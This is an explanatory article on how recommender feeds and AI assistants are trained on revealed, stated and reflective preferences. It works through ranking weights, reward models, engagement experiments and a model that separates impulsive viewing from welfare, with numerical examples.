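# Stated, revealed and reflective preferences as training objectives for recommender systems and AI assistants

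## The three kinds of preference and where they enter training

Revealed, stated and reflective preferences are three kinds of evidence about what a person wants. Revealed preferences are what the person does, stated preferences are what they say when asked, and reflective preferences are what they judge after thinking it over. Developers train recommender systems and AI assistants on this evidence. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a recommender system as an algorithm that picks which items from a large set a user will see. The Facebook feed and the YouTube homepage are familiar examples. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, writes an answer to whatever the user types.

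To train a recommender system or an AI assistant, engineers choose an objective, a number that a good system should raise, and a program repeatedly adjusts the system to increase that number. No instrument measures what people want, so the number has to come from a substitute, such as clicks or survey answers, and the system gets good at producing that substitute.

### Doing, saying and thinking it over

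A person's revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from what they do. Stafford explains in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* that the idea has high standing in economics because it seems to show what people want regardless of what they say. People say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger at every meal, or say they want independent bookshops in the town centre but buy their books online. On a platform, the evidence is engagement signals, which are logged actions on an item (a click, a like, a comment, the seconds watched), and retention, which is whether and how often people come back. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the usual accuracy measures for recommenders treat such behaviour as the ground truth about satisfaction.

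Stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. Platforms mostly ask through item-level surveys, which are about one item ("Was this video worth your time?"), or user-level surveys, which are about the person's overall experience or attitude.

Reflective preference is what a person wants after considering the matter, including which of their own wants they endorse. The idea of endorsing a want comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separated first-order desires (wanting a cigarette) from second-order ones (wanting not to want it). Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies the distinction to recommenders and illustrates it with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer and works as one every day, but she does not endorse that want and would rather be a painter.

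Ashton and Franklin (2022) call a preference about a preference a meta-preference, and they combine it with ordinary liking and disliking. In their terms, someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who enjoys it and is content to enjoy it has a righteous pleasure. A person who can't stand opera and regrets it would have a guilty hatred. A click log can miss the difference between guilty and righteous pleasure, because both viewers may watch the same film to the end and leave identical records.

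One person's stated, revealed and reflective preferences can all differ. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of very short videos, through the example of an imagined user called Alice. She would like to see more scientific fun facts and watch fewer video-game clips, which she finds overly engaging. Suppose (this part is not in the paper) that one evening she watches eleven game clips and two science clips, and that YouTube asks her to rate one of each. She enjoyed both, so she gives both four stars. Her behaviour strongly favours the game clips, her survey answers are a tie, and her considered view favours science, so training on each would produce a different feed.

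People have to report their reflective preferences as well as their stated ones, but Barua and colleagues separate the two because people can give a stated preference on demand, whereas a reflective preference emerges over time as they weigh their goals and values and how they want a feed to use their attention. In the paper's example, Alice looks over a summary of her viewing and notices that she also likes history, which she had not thought to ask for. Brown cites a stronger claim from psychology, that people construct some preferences only when someone elicits them. The lawyer, for example, may have had no settled wish to paint until a colleague asked whether she saw herself practising law for ever. If that is right, there is sometimes no existing reflective preference to measure, and the way the question is asked helps shape the answer.

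The three kinds of preference can be roughly ordered by how much thought lies behind the signal. Clicks and views are at the low end. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that they record fast, automatic responses more than deliberate ones. Behaviour varies, though, and following an author or writing a long comment takes more intention than a click. Survey answers vary too, and one tapped within two seconds between videos may be hardly more reflective than a click. Research reviewed in *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that the same user rates the same item differently on different occasions, and that displaying a predicted rating shifts the user's own rating towards it.

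Schnabel (2020) describes an older, customary division between implicit feedback, which a system records passively, and explicit feedback, which it collects by asking people to rate or label things. Explicit feedback includes both a two-second tap and an answer reached after an afternoon's deliberation. Similarly, calling a preference "stated" means only that somebody asked for it, however much or little the person thought before answering.

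### From candidate items to a ranked list

*Recommender Systems 101* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) describes the stages in which a large feed chooses what to show. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A rough procedure that takes little computation then selects candidates from what may be billions of remaining items; Brown puts the typical number of candidates at about 500 per user. The feed gives each candidate a ranking score and orders the candidates by it. A last pass adjusts the order, for instance to keep one creator from filling the top of the list.

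Preferences enter mainly through the ranking score. X (2026), in the notes to the code for its "For You" feed, describes a neural network that takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen different actions by that user. The score is then a weighted sum:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Liking, replying and reposting carry positive weights. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative ones.

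In August 2026 X published the weights too. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of times the action has occurred, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers explained that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If the probability of a like is p, then for an average post the like term adds 0.5p and the report term subtracts less than 0.234p, which is less than half as much.

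Platforms adjust these weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, which discusses an earlier release from the same company. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of X's later releases, reports that the weight on "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72 some time after 24 November, and lists the weight on likes as 0.708.

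Nearly every term in X's formula concerns something the viewer might do, so the formula mostly serves revealed preference. The "not interested" button is a partial exception, since pressing it is an action but also an explicit statement of preference. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) classes such buttons as user controls, separate from engagement. It counts a like as engagement because other people can see it and because it does not directly set what the feed shows. The paper is the write-up of a workshop with participants from seven large platforms and several research institutions.

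Survey answers can be included in the same weighted sum. Because very few people answer surveys, engineers train a survey prediction model on the available answers to estimate what any user would say about any item, and they give that estimate its own weight. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is no different in principle from predicting a like. Reflective judgments could be added the same way if anyone collected enough of them.

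Some terms have nothing to do with the viewer's preferences. For example, a simplified formula that Brown reproduces subtracts, for every viewer, ten times the probability that an item is clickbait.

### From ratings to a reward model

An assistant has no stock of items to rank. It composes its answer a fragment at a time, so its developers need a way of scoring text that did not exist a moment earlier. The standard method starts with a language model, a network that has learned from a great deal of writing to predict what comes next. The developers give it a prompt, have it write two answers, and ask a person which is better. From many such comparisons they train a second network, the reward model, to attach a number r to any answer, so that the gap between two numbers matches the choices the raters made:

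P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that each wins half the time. If A scores one point higher, the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88%.

The next step is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant drifts far from the language model it started as, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what the raters saw.

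A rater's choice between two answers is a stated preference, though the rater is often a paid worker rather than the user who will rely on the answer. Developers can also draw on users' own ratings. They could train on revealed preference by rewarding whatever brings users back the next day, or get somewhat closer to reflective preference by asking raters to check the facts and think before choosing. The reward model's arithmetic is the same in each case, and it doesn't account for how long a choice took unless developers include that information.

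For X's feed, an engineer sets the weight of a reply relative to a report, and outsiders can look it up. A reward model also weighs qualities against each other, such as accuracy and a pleasant tone, but nobody wrote those weights down; they are implied by the raters' choices. Training a reward model this way also assumes that preferences represent human values well enough to aim at. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies this assumption as dominant in work on aligning AI with human values, and disputes it.

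### Company goal, launch test, ranking term

People often say that a platform "maximizes engagement", which can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a measure can be an objective. The highest is the company goal, such as revenue or the number of daily active users. The second is the team goal, which typically covers six to twelve months and which the team checks against a holdout group of users who stay on the old version throughout. The third is the criterion for launching a change. Engineers run an A/B test, usually for one or two weeks, in which they give the new version to a random set of users and compare them with the rest. The lowest is a term in the ranking score, such as the probability that a given user clicks on a given item.

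Measures at different levels can disagree. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking score, mainly the penalties on clickbait and "adsfarm" content. Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown), but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A two-week launch test would probably have favoured dropping the penalties, whereas a team with a two-year holdout group would have wanted to restore them.

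A company also cannot score items directly by its top-level goal, such as retention. Retention takes months to observe, while the system has to rank a video now, and the workshop participants knew of no agreed method for finding the scoring weights that maximize long-term retention. So engineers rank by things they can predict for each item and hope that doing so serves the company's goal.

The levels also complicate any claim that a platform "listens to its users". Retention is a revealed preference because it measures whether users come back, though it takes longer to observe than a click. If a team keeps survey answers in the ranking score only while they raise retention, it is using stated preferences to optimise for a revealed one.

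### Four videos, four winners

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. A feed has one free slot and four candidate videos. "Worth your time" is the share of viewers who would say yes to that question right after watching, and "glad on reflection" is the share who, thinking back a week later, would be glad they had watched.

| Video | Chance of a click | Seconds watched if clicked | Expected seconds per showing | "Worth your time" | Glad on reflection |
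|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage headline | 0.30 | 20 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Cliffhanger serial | 0.20 | 90 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Comedy sketch | 0.15 | 60 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Language lesson | 0.08 | 100 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Expected seconds are the chance of a click multiplied by the seconds watched after one, so the serial gets 0.20 × 90 = 18. Clicks and expected seconds both measure revealed preference, but the outrage headline ranks first by clicks and the serial ranks first by expected seconds. The comedy sketch ranks first in the survey answers, and the language lesson, which comes last on clicks, ranks first in the reflective judgments.

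The lesson wins on reflective preference when the rate is measured among people who watched, as in the last two columns. If the engineers count glad viewers per showing instead, they have to multiply by the chance of a click, which gives the lesson 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.06 and the sketch 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075, so the sketch wins. A platform that has settled on reflective preference must still decide which of these two rates to maximize.

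Real feeds combine signals, and the weights determine how much of one signal the platform will give up for another. Suppose a video's score is its expected viewing time in seconds plus w times its "worth your time" rate. The serial scores 18 + 0.5w and the sketch 9 + 0.8w, so the sketch ranks higher only when w is above 30. At a weight of 30, the platform is willing to give up 0.3 seconds of expected viewing for each extra percentage point of viewers who call a video worth their time. At a weight of 10, the serial would still rank first, but the company could truthfully say that it uses surveys in its ranking.

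Suppose the engineers choose a weight of 40 and the sketch takes the slot. If the launch criterion is still time watched, the change will fail its A/B test, because expected viewing in that slot will fall from 18 seconds to 9.

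## Training on clicks and watch time

Most large feeds rank posts mainly by predictions of what the user will do, a method known as engagement-based ranking. Cunningham and colleagues list Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram, Twitter (now X) and Reddit among the platforms that switched to it from a chronological feed or another algorithm. They date the switch to 2016 for Instagram and Twitter and 2021 for Reddit. A chronological feed shows the newest posts from followed accounts first, with little or no prediction.

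### From the log to the launch

Each time the feed shows an item, the platform logs who saw it, when, on what device, and what the person did next. Using this log, engineers train a predictor for each action they care about. The click predictor estimates the chance of a click for each of millions of past showings, and a program adjusts it to make the estimates more accurate. Much of the useful information is simple, such as how often this user has clicked on similar posts and how often other people have clicked on this one.

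Meta says that Facebook's Feed ranks posts using thousands of input signals, including the phone's battery level, and more than 100 prediction models. The models it uses most estimate, among other things, whether the user will click on some part of a post, share it, look through its comments or watch its video, and for how long. A less frequently used group includes a model that predicts whether the user would call the post "worth your time".

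Next, the engineers choose a weight for each prediction, and the system adds up the weighted predictions. Unlike X, Meta doesn't publish its weights, but it explains that each prediction's influence varies from person to person. If someone never presses "like", for instance, the time they spend reading may be a better guide.

Teams then use A/B tests to decide whether to change the formula. For example, a team might raise the weight on replies from 5 to 6 for some users. If clicks, time spent and days active rise among those users, the team launches the change and tries another.

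### Why the best weights are hard to find

A company that wants to keep people coming back for years should choose the weights that best achieve this. It can look for those weights by running experiments or analyzing its logs, but both methods have serious problems.

Experiments are slow and require huge numbers of people. Suppose 60% of users open an app on a given day and a better weight would raise that to 60.1%. On a simple one-day count, a team would need about 3.8 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large platform can run one test of that size, but if a formula has fifteen weights and the team wants to try three values of each, there are more than 14 million combinations. The effect on retention may also take months to appear. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in practice, platforms can explore only a small part of the possible range.

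Using logs avoids the wait, because the platform already has years of them, and gives more precise estimates. But those estimates are biased. People who write many comments may return more often, but perhaps because having friends on the platform leads them to do both. Showing comment-provoking posts to people without friends there might not make them return more often. Engineers can adjust for differences between users that they have recorded, but they can't confidently adjust for unrecorded ones.

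So teams rely partly on rules of thumb. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had generally found that actions involving more time, effort or intention improved retention more. For example, they would give a long comment more weight than a short one, and they rated bookmarking an item or following its author highly.

### Engagement-based feeds against chronological ones

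Behaviour is attractive to train on because it costs almost nothing to collect, every user produces it, and it arrives within seconds, even for items that no survey will ever ask about. It also lets a feed adapt quickly without asking users any questions. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mental-health recommendations, used test accounts that began with searches on the subject. On the first day, sensitive content made up 31–36% of their feeds. The accounts then differed only in how they behaved. By the seventh day, the share was about 42% for accounts that engaged with such videos, 15–19% for passive ones and 8–12% for those that avoided them. But engagement alone could not distinguish a viewer who wanted more of these videos from one who was in distress.

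The main evidence that engagement-based ranking works, at least by the platforms' own measures, comes from experiments that removed it. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users' time on the site was down 3% after 10 days and still falling when the test ended.

In a later, larger experiment during the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). Time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The two Facebook tests used different feeds and different people, so their results can't be combined into one trend over time, but the 2018 figure probably understates the eventual loss.

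Twitter's experiment has run for much longer. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) explains that the company has kept a random 1% of accounts without the ranking algorithm since June 2016 and compared them with another 4% that have it. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) reports that members of this holdout group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than accounts with the algorithm. Brief annoyance at an unfamiliar feed can't explain an effect that large years into the experiment.

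However, these experiments do not isolate the effect of engagement prediction. The ordinary feeds also used quality terms and many other adjustments, and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some filters. Losing some of these adjustments may explain why untrustworthy content increased when Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram according to Cunningham and colleagues. The experiments also changed only what the participants saw. Everyone else kept posting for an audience with ranked feeds, and *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the 2020 study therefore leaves out any effect of ranking on what people choose to post.

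*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a study that did not depend on a platform's cooperation, found a smaller and lopsided effect. The researchers paid X users to stay on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. Switching the other way lowered it by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. The researchers found that it led users to follow conservative activist accounts and that they kept following them after switching it off, so their chronological feeds still carried some of its influence.

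### What people say about the two feeds

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a poll reported in the press by the end of August 2026, found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, however, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) interprets this as a sign that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. That may be true, but people who liked it from the start would also be likely to become heavy users, and a single poll can't distinguish between these explanations. Preferences also vary with age. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. The share of under-30s who preferred algorithmic feeds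 had risen from 38% in March 2023.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about particular feeds from these answers. In YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, people rated short descriptions rather than actual feeds, and 76% thought a chronological display would be good for a platform to have, compared with 48% for an algorithmic one. Yet 76% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study had been using X's algorithmic feed before the study began. That feed was the default, so their use of it is weak evidence that they had chosen it.

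The polls and the experiments can both be right, because a poll counts each user equally, while total time spent gives more weight to heavy users. If one of ten users spends five hours a day on a platform and the other nine spend half an hour each, the heavy user accounts for 5 of the 9.5 hours. If a new feed adds an hour to the heavy user's daily time and takes five minutes from each of the others, total time rises by 15 minutes, even if nine of the ten users like the feed less.

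People can also use a feed less without enjoying it less. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports on a study using the social network Bluesky. A chronological feed exposed people to less contentious content than engagement-based ranking did, and they still had a positive experience. People given a "diversified extremity" feed, a redesign meant to curb toxic content, also had a positive experience.

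### Clickbait and YouTube's change of 2012

People click on an item before seeing its content. A system trained on clicks therefore learns which headlines and thumbnails make people curious, and it gets no penalty when the item disappoints. Publishers notice which headlines spread and write more like them.

This distortion shows up as a high click rate followed by quick exits, as with the outrage headline in the earlier example of four videos. Tracking what people do after they click, or whether they click on the same publisher again a month later, would reveal it.

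According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube switched in 2012 from maximizing clicks to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short run, but retention rose in the long run. YouTube later added satisfaction surveys because watch time has its own distortions.

### Videos that are long or hard to leave

Ranking by watch time can favor videos just because they are long. Suppose viewers watch an average of 30% of a twenty-minute video and all of a three-minute one. The long video earns 360 seconds and the short one 180, so a system that ranks by expected seconds puts the long video first, even though most people abandoned it. Engineers can check for this by plotting watch time against length. If longer videos score higher even when few people finish them, the system has partly learned to favor length. Comparing each video only with others of similar length removes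 much of the effect.

Videos that people finish but wish they had stopped watching are a harder case. Cliffhangers keep people watching by withholding the outcome, and autoplay starts the next video unless they stop it. As with guilty pleasures, watch time doesn't measure the regret. One warning sign is longer sessions without more frequent visits.

The effect of a ranking change on watch time can also reverse. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. In the first weeks, the drop would have looked like evidence that people wanted tabloid videos.

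This reversal does not always appear, at least not within a few weeks. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Participants spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Training a feed on time spent would therefore favor toxic posts. The drop in time does not show whether a given participant had enjoyed the fights or had found them hard to walk away from.

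### Comments and Facebook's change of 2018

In its early days, Facebook's algorithm optimized for clicks, likes, comments and total time, according to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. In 2018 the company tried to reward better behaviour, announcing that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts likely to get people talking to each other, over posts they would just scroll through or watch.

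Training on comments had a reasonable basis, since comments take effort and tend to correlate with user retention. But people also comment to quarrel. A model trained to predict comments gives a high score to any post likely to attract them, whether the replies are congratulations or insults. Once people see that quarrels get attention, they have a reason to start more of them. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* uses Facebook's history to illustrate how little control engineers have over the result when users adapt to a new metric.

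Cunningham and colleagues describe a leaked internal analysis from 2019 in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's own scale. In a 2020 analysis based on surveys, posts with very high reach were more often "bad for the world" and less often "good for the world" than average. Other leaked analyses found that highly engaging posts about politics and health tended to be of low quality. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up the feed.

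Such a correlation between high engagement and low quality can appear among the posts users see even if the two are unrelated among all the posts people write. If the feed penalizes low quality, a bad post reaches users only when its predicted engagement is high enough to outweigh the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem, though the workshop participants thought there was often enough evidence of a real negative relationship between engagement and quality. The correlations also don't show how much of the harm came from the 2018 change. Facebook already had trouble with engaging but false posts in 2016, when half of its most-engaged-with posts about the US election were misinformation.

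The most direct check is to ask a random sample of viewers about the posts that draw the most comments. If they rate those posts worse than ordinary ones, the comment predictor is detecting something people don't value. Meta has kept a version of the 2018 idea. Its account of Feed ranking lists a prediction of how likely a user is to "meaningfully interact" with a post. This prediction combines comments, likes, reactions, shares and viewing time.

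### Popular items and very active users

Feeds often predict a person's tastes from the behaviour of similar people, a technique called collaborative filtering. One version puts users in the rows of a table and items in the columns, then fills in the missing entries using a small number of broad patterns. This works well for people with common tastes, but *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) proves that it can fail people with unusual ones.

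In an invented example, six users each like the same three popular films, and two other users each like the same two obscure ones. A matrix records each like as 1 and everything else as 0. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is the square root of the number of 1s in it, so the popular pattern has strength √18, or about 4.2, and the obscure one has strength √4, or 2. If the system has room for only one pattern, the best approximation keeps the popular one and puts 0 everywhere else. The system then predicts that the last two users like nothing, even the films they have already said they like, and has no better option than to recommend the popular films to them.

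Real systems keep many more patterns, but they must fit far more tastes into them. Fedorova and colleagues also trained a recommender on data from Goodreads, a site where readers log their books, and found that it mainly offered popular titles to readers who would have preferred niche ones. A feed can make this worse over time, because an item it never shows cannot collect the clicks that would get it shown.

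An average accuracy score hides the problem, since most users have fairly common tastes. Engineers can detect it by measuring accuracy separately for users with unusual tastes, or by checking whether each person's recommendations are more popular than the items that person searches for.

Very active users also distort the data. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users commonly accounts for most engagement. If 10 of 100 users each press "like" 200 times a month and the other 90 press it 5 times each, the first group supplies 2,000 of the 2,450 likes, or 82%. A predictor trained with equal weight on every like will mostly learn what those 10 people like. It can still personalize its predictions, but it has much less data on each of the other users, and an item's overall popularity will largely reflect the tastes of those 10.

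A team can check how much this matters by retraining the predictor so that each person counts equally, however many times they clicked, and seeing which items change rank. It can also compare the most-liked items with the survey answers of a random sample of users. A large gap in either comparison means that the feed has been reflecting the preferences of its most active users.

### Users who know the feed is learning

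Many people know roughly how a feed works, and some of them click to influence what it shows them. Fedorova and colleagues give the example of someone with a niche interest who likes and watches more content about it than she wants to at that moment, so that the feed will show her more later. Her behaviour is a misleading record of what she wanted at the time, but it may be a better guide to what she wants from the feed than a click made without thinking about its effect.

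Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Some take part in organized campaigns to boost authors or creators whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

Such campaigns can improve recommendations. In the model, a group of mainstream users gives extra attention to a niche item, which strengthens the niche pattern until the system takes it into account. If they give it too much attention, the system starts to misclassify them as niche fans. The researchers simulated this on the Goodreads data by having 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books add a niche book to their shelves, along with earlier books by niche authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

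A group could use the same method to promote a scam or bury a rival, and the usual engagement figures would not reveal it. In the model, a platform that seeks to maximize engagement benefits from the campaign because the extra activity adds to its total. To detect the campaign, engineers have to look for actions that don't fit the people taking them, such as likes on videos nobody watched, or a burst of interest in an obscure author from accounts that had never read anything similar.

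## Separating impulse from value in behaviour data

Watch time can rise because a feed has improved or because it has become harder to leave. Engineers who see only watch time can't tell which, even if they only want to make users happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform in this position to a party host who finds that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest might love a refill, or might hope the host will move the bowl away.

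### One user with two decision systems

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this problem into a mathematical model. One user goes through a feed item by item, and two systems in the user's mind decide when to stop. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item just seen, while System 2 looks ahead. The researchers treat System 2's preferences as the user's actual ones, although it is open to philosophical doubt whether people have a deliberate inner self of this kind. The model has four parameters:

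| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| v̄ | Value | What System 2 gains, on average, from an item while it still wants more |
| W | Outside option | What the user could gain elsewhere in the time one item takes |
| q | Span | The chance, after each item, that System 2 still wants more |
| p | Moreishness | The chance that an item hooks System 1, so that the user goes on to the next one automatically |

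At the start of a session, System 2 wants to be there. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item gives the user v̄ − W more than they would have got elsewhere. Once System 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook System 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W, because they get nothing from it and miss out on whatever else they could be doing. Adding the two parts together gives:

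expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected welfare is negative, System 2 keeps the user from opening the app at all. The platform can record session length but not welfare.

### Two changes that look the same in the log

As an invented example of how this can go wrong, suppose W = 1, v̄ = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5. System 2 wants five items on average and System 1 adds one more, so the session lasts six items. The user's welfare is 5 − 1 = 4.

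Suppose the engineers favour videos with cliffhanger endings, which raises p to 0.75. System 2 still accounts for five items, but System 1 now adds three, so the session grows to eight items and welfare falls to 5 − 3 = 2.

Now suppose they leave the endings unchanged and offer videos on more of the subjects the user cares about, which raises q to 6/7. System 2 wants seven items and System 1 adds one. The session again grows to eight items, but this time welfare rises to 7 − 1 = 6.

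In an A/B test, both changes would lengthen sessions by a third. A team judging them by session length would have no reason to prefer one to the other, even though the cliffhangers halve the user's welfare and the wider range of subjects raises it by half.

If the team keeps adding cliffhangers because each test succeeds, the results go on improving until the user suddenly leaves:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
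|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are always longest at the point where the user gets nothing out of visiting. They suggest this may be why some of a platform's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose p starts at 0 and each increase in p raises v̄ by the same amount, with the other numbers as before. Welfare then peaks when p is about 0.55 and sessions last about 6.2 items. Session length peaks at 14.5 items, when p is about 0.9 and welfare is back to zero. A team could therefore help its users by lengthening sessions up to a point, but it couldn't tell from session lengths where that point was.

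Longer sessions can also be worse for the user without any impulsive viewing. If p is 0 and some short, useful repair videos (v̄ = 2, q = 0.8) are replaced with a drawn-out series on the same repairs (v̄ = 1.3, q = 0.9), sessions double from five items to ten, while welfare drops from 5 to 3. The user deliberately stays longer because the job now takes more time.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the content that maximizes session length can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value. If nothing in a feed is very moreish and everything in it is about equally valuable, maximizing session length does almost as well as maximizing welfare.

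### What a platform could measure

Session lengths alone can't separate these cases, but the number of people who visit at all can help. Suppose half the users have an outside option of 1, as before, and the other half have a better one, with W = 1.5. In the original feed, the second group's welfare is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, so they visit. With the cliffhangers it is 2.5 − 4.5 = −2, so they quit. The average session rises from six items to eight, but total viewing falls by a third. The wider range of subjects would have kept both groups.

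A platform could also ask people after a session whether it had been worth their time. To detect the damage from the cliffhangers, it would need to compare average ratings between the two groups in the A/B test, where welfare is 4 without them and 2 with them. Comparing sessions by length would not reveal the damage, because longer sessions in the example get better ratings even in the feed with the cliffhangers. One-item sessions there have an average welfare of 1 and ten-item sessions about 2, since people who stay longer have usually found more that they wanted. According to a theorem in the paper, once sessions are long enough, extra length goes with higher welfare if q is greater than p, as it is here, and with lower welfare if p is greater than q.

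A platform could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare that with how much they do spend. In the original feed, the user wants to watch five items and watches six. With the cliffhangers, they still want five but watch eight. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing unwanted viewing, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing.

Small design changes can also help separate impulse from value. A reminder to take a break gives users a chance to engage System 2, so if many leave as soon as they see one, impulse was probably keeping them on the feed. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Both inferences depend on the engineers being right about how the feature affects people.

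A longer menu of videos is more likely to include something the user values, but also something that hooks System 1. The researchers calculated that the menu producing the longest sessions tends to have more videos than the one that is best for the user, but they also found a case where it has fewer.

The model is much simpler than a real feed. It draws every item from the same pool, so the feed doesn't adapt during a session. It assumes people can accurately judge how worthwhile a visit will be. It also assumes users don't change, so watching today doesn't create a habit that brings them back tomorrow.

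### Measuring the gap with time limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that measured both habits and unwanted use among about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Participants were recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants said were especially tempting.

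In one experiment, randomly chosen participants could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people who reached a limit couldn't immediately override it. They were therefore deciding how much to use an app tomorrow, without the next video in front of them. Setting a limit is still behaviour, but it comes closer to reflective preference than a decision to keep scrolling does.

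Although setting limits was optional and the experiment didn't reward it, 78% of the participants who had the feature set limits that restricted their use, and kept using them into the final weeks. Access to the feature reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to it.

Separately, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during a three-week period. The group used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, a drop of 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as evidence of habit, in which using the apps less for a while makes people want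 them less later.

People in both groups became less likely to report using their phones mindlessly, for longer than they intended, or at the expense of sleep. They also said their screen time was closer to their ideal. These answers support the view that they hadn't wanted to spend much of the screen time they gave up.

The researchers fitted an economic model to the results to estimate the total effect of self-control problems, which they define as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance. The model predicts that without these problems, people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day (31% less) on the six apps. This is more than double the measured effect of the limits because overuse on one day strengthens the habit and increases use on later days.

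The 22-minute reduction was measured directly, but the 31% depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The researchers also assume that the limits removed self-control problems entirely. If the limits only partly removed them, the true share would be higher. The surveys guided people to set limits that matched their ideal screen time, and Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering the feature would have reduced use less. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief of June 2026, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song again attribute about one-third of social media use to addiction, but they draw on the same experiment.

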